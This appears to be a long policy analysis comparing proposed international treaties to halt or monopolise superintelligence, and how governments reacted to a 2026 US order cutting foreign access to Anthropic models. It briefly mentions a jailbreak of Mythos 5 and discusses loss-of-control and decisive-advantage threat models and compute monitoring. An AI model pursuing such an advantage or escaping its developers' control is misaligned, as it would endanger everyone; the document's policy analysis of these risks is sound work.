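Miotti and several co-authors returned to the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Its early measures aim to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A treaty would then create an international commission to set the rules, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a laboratory called GUARD to pool research on safe AI. Separating the laboratory from the commission is an improvement on the consultants' 1946 proposal, which had one body both run the plants and watch for cheating. Researchers who want to build something have a reason to conclude that it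 is safe, so it helps if someone else makes that judgement.

Scher and colleagues object to joint projects for a more basic reason, which is that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to make superintelligent systems share human values. A single laboratory would have no rival to beat, which helps a great deal if the main danger is a race. But if the danger is mainly that no one understands what they are building, an international staff could make the same fatal mistake as a private company, only later.

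### An American majority: "Intelsat for AGI"

The fullest plan for a consortium is *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It models the consortium on Intelsat and defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence, so the plan is for a monopoly rather than a halt. The monopoly is meant to let the project slow down at dangerous moments, when even a pause of a few months could be valuable.

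The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later, as could companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a founder but could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei".

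| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, deciding when to deploy a model, refusing a new member, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. If every share voted, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so the founders together could only just pass one without other shareholders' votes.

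In practice the American position might be much stronger, because companies can buy equity but get no votes. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that non-members' shares carry no votes either. Suppose the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing has no votes, and companies buy 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale. That leaves 78 per cent of the equity with votes. If major decisions require two-thirds of the voting equity, the American 52 per cent is exactly enough, and the United States could make all of them alone. Forethought's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

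One of Forethought's main aims is that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. Yet it also tells American readers that the plan would entrench US dominance through a monopoly "which it largely controls". It admits that the plan underrepresents most of the world's people, and defends the United States' 52 per cent share by arguing that the country would probably not accept less.

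Other safeguards are physical. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of each founding member could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and give each founder a part, so that no founder could simply copy the whole model. Forethought suspects that the United States might refuse the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and destroy only those chips. Under this version, a small founder could leave with its contribution but could not stop the project.

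Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved, and to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Non-members that respect the same limit and do not attack members would be in good standing. The project could change the limit over time. Changing it is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently change it for everyone, unless doing so counts as an amendment to the treaty.

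A country in good standing would receive:

- a share of the project's profits,
- the right to buy access to the models that the project chooses to release, and to trade for new products,
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty or persecute people on its soil,
- a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable.

Half of the 10 per cent reserve is split equally among countries, and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would own about 0.08 per cent of the project: 0.026 per cent from the equal half and 0.05 per cent from the population half. The American share would be almost 700 times as large. Still, 0.08 per cent of a company that did most of the world's work could be worth more than such a country's present income. The promise of profits is also firmer than the NPT's promise to help with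 nuclear energy, because the proposed treaty would fix the percentage.

The promise about sovereignty is a kind of security assurance, which the NPT's sponsors refused to put in their treaty. But enforcing the agreement takes a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block any action against itself. Members also decide by a two-thirds vote whether an outsider is in good standing, and a country that is not loses every benefit and all AI-related trade. Unlike members, even outsiders in good standing could not buy the most advanced chips.

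The arrangement is interim, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members could threaten to compete when they renegotiated, but the AGI project's talks could take place up to five years after it had built AGI, when a country outside the project might have very little bargaining power left. Forethought's author is now less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI behave as its owners intend.

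### Chips as the price of admission

Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify countries that regulate their most advanced AI properly. A Secure Chips Agreement, which he compares with the NPT, would stop countries without a certificate from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with private companies.

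Any country can earn the right to buy chips through good regulation, an exemption based on conduct. The closest parallel in the NPT is its rule that nuclear exports require safeguards. However, good regulation doesn't earn a country a place in the joint project, because membership depends on an alliance with the United States. China could in principle have excellent regulation and plenty of certified chips while the leading project remained American. Outsiders would get more computing power than under Forethought's plan, but less of a claim on the profits.

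### Two governments in charge

According to Tremlett (2026), Kokotajlo and five co-authors published their own plan in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Each could then take the time it needed to become confident in its systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Alexander, who had defended the Statement against Ball, introduced the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a wish list, not a prediction. The plan gives the specifics Ball demanded, but joint control of frontier AI by two governments is fairly close to the cartel he warned about.

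The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, tries to avoid having a builder at all. No party may develop superintelligence, including the United States and China. The draft sets three main limits on training:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
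| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |

The top limit is a thousandth of Forethought's, and developers had already exceeded it by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but Ball's worry that a ban would catch useful systems clearly applies to new ones. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods achieve more with each operation.

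A second rule would make the limits harder to evade. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running continuously at that rate, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach 10²², so a small hidden cluster could still break the rule on approval.

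Chip limits alone would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 243 times as many. They therefore also propose restricting research into better training methods and allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10²² operations. No previous ban that exempted some possessors restricted ordinary scientific work quite so much, though the consultants of 1946 did want to reserve research on atomic explosives for their Authority.

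Everyone would have the same duty not to build superintelligence, but control would be very unequal. An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could admit other members and invite selected states to join its discussions as non-voting participants. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A French university training a mid-sized model in Paris would need permission from the United States and China. An American company would need China's permission too, which is a real concession by the leading state.

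Surprise inspections would also need the Council's consensus, so the two powers, unlike any other country, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The drafters expect the two powers to watch each other through their own intelligence services, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything it learned with both. Other parties would have much less assurance that the two powers were keeping their promises.

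The technical staff could still authorise training above the top limit for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medicine or other work they considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. Any party could apply for these exemptions, which depend on the purpose of the work. If many were granted, a large research programme could grow under a treaty that formally authorises no one to build superintelligence.

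The harshest rules are for states that refuse to join. They could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Parties would block exports to them, and could impose sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, a party could sabotage their projects, seize their chips or bomb their data centres. A state that never joined the NPT has no treaty duty to stay non-nuclear, and India used that freedom to build nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would allow no such freedom, because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

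A country with no realistic chance of hosting an authorised project may still prefer this to a consortium, because it would at least stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. A former British defence secretary makes a related argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, tying Britain's control over its own AI to a prohibition on superintelligence.

### When would the ban end?

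Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers should have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and should agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse, and the world should have created a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

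That last condition reintroduces the authorised builder. Ball said that a conditional ban would need one to collect the evidence. In this draft, the builder appears only after most of the evidence is supposed to be in. The delay answers only part of his argument. Scientists can learn a good deal from existing models without giving anyone a monopoly on stronger ones, but one project would still control the first really capable system.

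Finke compares possible conditions for ending a limit on AI training. Using his own judgement, he rates each on whether it tracks the real danger, whether states could check that it had been met, and how much freedom it leaves governments.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
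| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

A global project is easy to verify because everyone can see whether it exists. It would remove some of the pressure to race and let the members spend more on safety, but it would not by itself make AI safe. Finke also notes that the project might become powerful compared with the states that created it, so governments might never want to set it up. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

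The Statement's test of scientific consensus belongs in the last row. Finke considers a council of experts that would tell governments when to relax the limit, and sees two problems. Governments might weigh the dangers differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment than extinction. They might also be more or less cautious than the experts, and would then resent being bound by the council's verdict. Scientists might also never agree that superintelligence is safe, much as the smallpox experts kept finding reasons for more research.

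He would postpone the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

The Statement's ban stays until people agree to lift it, which gives doubters the advantage, whereas the limits in Finke's plan lapse unless there is a fresh agreement to extend them. A government that wanted to build could therefore refuse to extend the limits and wait. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final year getting ready. On the other hand, states may be more willing to sign something that expires, and those left outside an authorised project would get a regular chance to renegotiate, which the NPT's members gave up in 1995. Finke suggests that if unanimity proved too hard,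 a designated group of signatories could approve the next phase. That would give the group a privileged vote even if the limits bound everyone equally.

He would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, the leading states could leave the agreement before the outsider finished building its data centre. He would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically develop advanced AI. The right to leave therefore depends on how well the treaty prevents outsiders from doing so, which gives its leading members a further reason to restrict chip exports.

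### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who may build | What others may do | Who votes | What outsiders receive | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One joint facility | Make narrow AI | Member states | Benefits if they sign | No set date |
| *A Narrow Path* | An international laboratory, within limits | Work under the commission's rules | Member states | Benefits if they sign | Aims at 20 years without superintelligence |
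| Forethought | A US-led consortium | Train up to 10²⁷ FLOP, or more with approval | Shareholding states; the US has 52% | Part of a 10% equity reserve, access to released models and a promise of non-interference | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Belfield | A project of the US and its allies | Regulate their own AI and buy chips if certified | The US and its allies, within the project | Advanced chips | No set date |
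| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | Train up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | The US and China, by consensus | Supervised use of AI chips if they join, and none if they refuse | When alignment is reliable, misuse is under control and a monitored global project exists |

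## How have states reacted to unequal access to AI?

No government has yet had to vote on a superintelligence ban that exempts somebody else. The closest evidence is how governments reacted when the United States decided by itself which foreigners could have its best AI chips or models. The governments it shut out had not agreed to the restrictions and got nothing in return. Their reactions are good evidence of what they resent, but weaker evidence of how they would vote on a treaty, because a treaty could offer them money, access or safety.

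### The order of 12 June 2026

In the second week of June 2026, the American company Anthropic released the model Fable 5 to the public. It was a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees.

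Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the company could not verify the nationality of people on shared cloud systems. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* adds that some of the employees who created and maintain the models are foreigners. So for two weeks, a rule that applied only to foreigners had almost the same effect as a ban on everyone. Foreign governments still protested, apparently because only Washington could decide when anyone got the models back.

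American officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A White House official called the order a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the order was meant to keep infrastructure safe.

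The other suspected causes Froman mentions are Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and its decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that the order had gone out without a review by other agencies and did not need one. Foreign governments that did not know why they had lost access would have had little idea how to avoid losing it again.

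The US government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

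Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. In early July, Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Washington was still restricting the model and that only the original partners had access. Anthropic's announcement, which names both models, is better evidence of the legal position. But the end of the legal ban had changed little for India, which was still waiting for Mythos 5.

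### Allies asked to join the exempt group

Responding to US export controls on Anthropic, the European Commission's spokesman accepted that such models raise serious security concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). This objection is narrow because it leaves room to discriminate against countries that are not partners.

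Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order, after weeks of negotiation. After the order, the company could no longer grant access itself, so the EU had to negotiate with the White House. The British government asked for its own exemption, and The Next Web reports that the answer was "zero chance".

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda, who studies AI policy at a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" at the unequal treatment. President Macron said he had pressed the matter (Newsday, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with leaders and AI executives about giving "trusted partners" abroad access to the models. He expected progress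 within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

India began lobbying Washington and Anthropic for access in April, when it was missing from the first list of Mythos users, according to cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). At the G7, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that access should be "broad and inclusive" because no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, according to the text published by India's Prime Minister's Office. ThePrint reports that he also said democratic countries must have models that can protect their critical systems, and that the benefits of AI must reach the Global South, the world's poorer countries. His request was therefore also tiered, with democracies getting the models and other countries getting the benefits.

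India refused to sign the NPT partly because of its unequal terms. In 2026 India's top IT official, S. Krishnan, called the country "one of the trusted countries" seeking access to Mythos. An Indian technology lawyer quoted by Gupta wanted the government to ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least for published criteria.

These governments mostly wanted to join the privileged group, and few asked the United States to abolish it. A ban that exempts a possessor might prompt the same demand from capable states. However, the allies were asking for a product that Anthropic had been selling or offering them days earlier, and a seat in a project to build superintelligence would be a much larger request. Chatham House also expects a trusted-partner scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access, so admitting the allies could make the countries still excluded angrier.

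### The chip tiers of 2025

The United States had already tried to rank countries formally. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips:

- Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.
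- Everyone else was in a middle tier. Each of these countries could import roughly 50,000 top chips by the end of 2027, and trusted companies and cooperative governments could get more.

The ranking split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes this as a division between western Europe and much of the east, though Portugal and Austria were also in the middle tier. So were India, Israel and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on defence, protested against its middle-tier placement. The European Commission objected on behalf of the members that faced limits.

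Like South Korea, which resented Japan's freedom to enrich uranium, Poland could compare itself with a neighbour on better terms, in its case Germany.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected mainly that the rule would burden American firms, but it also said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Even the government that ranked these countries therefore saw their resentment as a drawback. The limits never took effect, so nobody can tell whether the middle tier would have got used to its position.

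The June 2026 order had no tiers and excluded all foreign states, including Britain, Poland and China. Britain and France had little to complain about for themselves in 2025, when they were in the top tier, but in 2026 their politicians were among the loudest critics. Excluding states equally gives them all the same grievance, which a ranking avoids by dividing them and satisfying the strongest. Forethought's proposed consortium is closer to a ranking, since it would leave France and India out of the founding group.

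### Did the excluded governments build their own AI?

Many politicians responded to the order by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and data that their own country controls. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was fairly mild, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

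It is harder to show that the order changed what governments did, because several of the largest programmes were older than it.

| Government | Measure | Date | Relation to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Package aiming at €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud and AI over a decade | 3 June | Nine days earlier |
| Canada | $2.3 billion national AI strategy | 4 June | Eight days earlier |
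| France | A model based on technology from Mistral, a French company, and a French supplier for an intelligence agency | 16 June | Announced four days later |
| South Korea | Project to build a Korean general-purpose model | Already under way | Officials expected to speed it up |
| India | Review of gaps in its AI strategy, and tests of critical software with other models | June and July | A response, at least in part |
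| European Union | Action plan on cybersecurity and AI | 7 July | Published 25 days later |

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports two weaknesses in the European package. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, with the rest open to all suppliers. Carney launched Canada's strategy, which included computing capacity under national control, more than a week before he drew his lesson from the order, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The order may have helped both governments defend their plans, but it can't have caused them.

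France made the most concrete announcement. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country would adopt the Mistral-based model, and that its domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Lecornu argued that recent days had shown France could not rely on its partners' goodwill for AI models. The announcement came four days after the order, but choosing a supplier for an intelligence agency normally takes much longer, so the order probably affected the announcement more than the choice of supplier.

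**South Korea** hedged by pursuing its own model while working with Anthropic. Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find weaknesses in software, at the start of June. They lost access about ten days later, before they had begun actively using the model, according to Herald Business. A body led by the National Security Office took charge of the response. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reported that the project to build a Korean model had become more urgent. In the same week, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which was opening an office in Seoul.

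The effect is clearest in **India**. After the order, the government asked its policy institute, NITI Aayog, to find gaps in the national AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them, according to Free Press Journal. Krishnan said India could not wait for Mythos and was testing critical software with models about 60 to 70 per cent as capable. He was also advising departments, but not requiring them, to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. India also kept asking for access to Mythos.

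**Singapore** reacted most calmly. Its digital ministry told parliament that frontier models meet only a small proportion of the country's AI needs (MDDI, 2026). The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to use several suppliers.

Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies worried that buying local would be inefficient. AI Frontiers argues that the short-term damage to Europe was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and remained available. A real superintelligence ban would leave no such substitute, so Europe's calm reaction may be a poor guide to how states would react to one.

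The order's effects could also come later. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which came out when Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry reports that about 46 governments were already funding some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. If funding slowly shifted between projects, the change would be easy to miss six months after the order.

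The participation condition suggests why a brief cut-off could still matter. For the hypothetical ally, joining was worth 6, including 3 from outside help, and building was worth 4. If the ally thinks it will lose that help with probability q, joining is worth 6 − 3q, so it refuses only when q is above two-thirds. Suppose it then invests in its own programme and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. Building is now worth 5.2, and the ally refuses when q is above about 0.27. A supplier that seems unreliable can therefore reduce the value of its promises and push its customers to improve their alternatives.

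Most governments are far from having such an alternative at the frontier. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures Nolan cites from the research group Epoch AI. The European package would average about $49 billion a year if fully funded. AI Frontiers notes that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

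Buying from a competitor is more realistic. Froman says foreign users must now choose between American models they might lose access to at any time and slightly less advanced open models, most of them Chinese. Companies in India were considering two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on their own machines.

### China and the developing countries

China had stated its position on 5 June, a week before the order, when foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). She also announced a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai that July, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

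In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to base in Shanghai. On 17 June 2026 the government said it was still preparing to set up the organisation and that all parties were welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Open membership would make it more equal than a consortium with a fixed list of founders. But its declared purpose is cooperation, and China has not offered to put its own laboratories under the organisation's control.

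China is less generous in practice than in its statements, in at least one respect. The chief technology officer of a South Korean chip company told Asia Business Daily that some Chinese models were already off limits to foreigners, so the American order did not surprise him much. But China also offers many countries downloadable models, which no government can switch off remotely.

China also complains on its own behalf. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb Chinese AI. In October the US government told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry said this was discriminatory and abused the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S.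 sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China can therefore present itself as a victim of exclusion, even though Scher and colleagues' treaty would make it one of only two states in control.

Developing countries have mostly asked for the means to use and build AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding, Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for help with skills, infrastructure and access, and it had more than 140 co-sponsors. In 2025 the Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member, and scheduled the first for July 2026. Chatham House doubted that the Dialogue could achieve much without the United States, which prefers to make deals with one country at a time.

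At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, delegates discussed sovereign AI and a possible coalition of "middle powers" at length. The American delegation offered partnerships to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and other technology, whose members include Japan, South Korea and Britain. Four months later, the order excluded citizens of all four countries despite their membership.

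Krishnan has since said that the United States assured India it would not cut off access to AI after providing it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. This assurance about supply resembles the security assurances that the nuclear powers gave outside the NPT. It does not cover which models India will get.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss advanced AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A month later, China's commerce ministry appealed to this dialogue in the same statement that attacked the American ban on Chinese products, so it evidently wanted direct talks with Washington even though it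 resented American restrictions.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China, in its own account, said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks recorded such an agreement.

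Neither summit announced limits on what other countries could build, so those countries had no rule to accept or reject. Some people outside the two governments already worried about where such a relationship might lead. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he did not want "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June order by proposing that the EU form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain to pool computing power.

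Such a group could have some bargaining power. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that American laboratories depend on foreign staff and customers. The United States would struggle to exclude all of these countries while relying on them. Forethought's plan would give the four supply-chain countries a stake, leaving the remaining outsiders with much less to withhold.

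## Would a nuclear-style bargain hold for superintelligence?

The June 2026 order deprived foreign governments of a useful product they had hoped to buy. Under a superintelligence ban with an exempt builder, they would also give up the right to make their own, and the builder might become far more powerful than any country has ever been. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics of the comparison say AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. She still thinks the history is useful, partly because it helps to know which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI.

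### Can inspectors separate safe uses from the forbidden one?

The NPT could offer its members nuclear power because a country can run reactors without building a bomb, although enrichment serves both purposes. Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous. He also thinks states would give up much more than they did under earlier bans. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. He is comparing a market with a company's share value, but the difference is still very large.

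The best reply is that a treaty can forbid one step in production and leave most uses alone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while running a finished model takes much less communication. Inspectors could therefore divide chips into small groups and limit the traffic between them. In Scher's example, each group of 64 chips processes part of the training data and then shares its changes to the model with the other groups. A limit on traffic would make this exchange very slow, but each group could still answer users' questions. Owners could also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could check by repeating a small piece of the work elsewhere. Scher says this research is at an early stage, and training methods that need less communication could defeat the traffic limits.

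The approach also assumes that no finished model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must also control its use, which requires more invasive inspection. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 because of what people could do with it. A treaty could therefore promise outsiders access to today's ordinary models fairly safely, but promising access to the most capable ones, which India and the EU asked for in 2026, would be much harder.

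### Is superintelligence worth more than a bomb?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best systems will also improve fastest. The leader could then keep pulling further ahead until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons gave no country such an advantage, and the American monopoly on them lasted only four years.

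Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that AI could give anyone such an advantage. The holder would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate, which is technically very demanding. Trying to build superintelligence alone is also worth less to a country that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose superintelligence is worth five times as much as a bomb to the invented ally in the participation condition, so that V rises from 12 to 60. With an even chance of success, staying out would be worth 28 and joining only 6. But if the ally's chance of success is 5 per cent, staying out is worth only 1, so it joins.

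The high value of superintelligence is therefore an obstacle mainly to winning the agreement of the United States and China, which have the best chance of building it. The obstacle is greatest for a plan that allows one of them to possess superintelligence and excludes the other.

### Danger from the exempt project

The five exempt states' nuclear arsenals also endanger outsiders, but mostly through war or accident. An exempt AI project could cause a catastrophe if it built the superintelligence the treaty authorised and its staff then lost control of it.

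*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the dangers of several possible futures. It rates an international halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a permanent bad regime. These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. The ratings do not cover a multinational project, which might face less pressure to race.

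To include this danger, the participation condition needs four more quantities. A state now joins if

R + (1 − d)T − D − qL ≥ pV − K − uL

Here d is the chance that the promised benefits never arrive, L is the loss from a catastrophe, q is the chance that the exempt project causes a catastrophe, and u is the chance of a catastrophe if the state's refusal breaks the ban. The table keeps the ally's original numbers and sets L at 100. All values are illustrative.

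| What the ally expects | d | q | u | Joining | Staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safer project and half the benefits | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −6 | Joins |
| A safer project and no benefits | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −2 | −6 | Joins |
| No gain in safety, but all the benefits | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −4 | −6 | Joins |
| No gain in safety and no benefits | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −7 | −6 | Refuses |

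The ally refuses only when it expects neither safety nor benefits. Even if it expects no benefits, it joins as long as the exempt project is at least one percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe than a broken ban. If it expects full benefits, it would accept a project up to two percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than a broken ban. Safety matters this much because L is so large. A government that thought a catastrophe unlikely or survivable would use a smaller L.

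The danger added by a refusal depends on which country refuses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country would catch up within a couple of years. An American or Chinese refusal would therefore wreck the ban quickly, and a refusal by France or South Korea might do so eventually.

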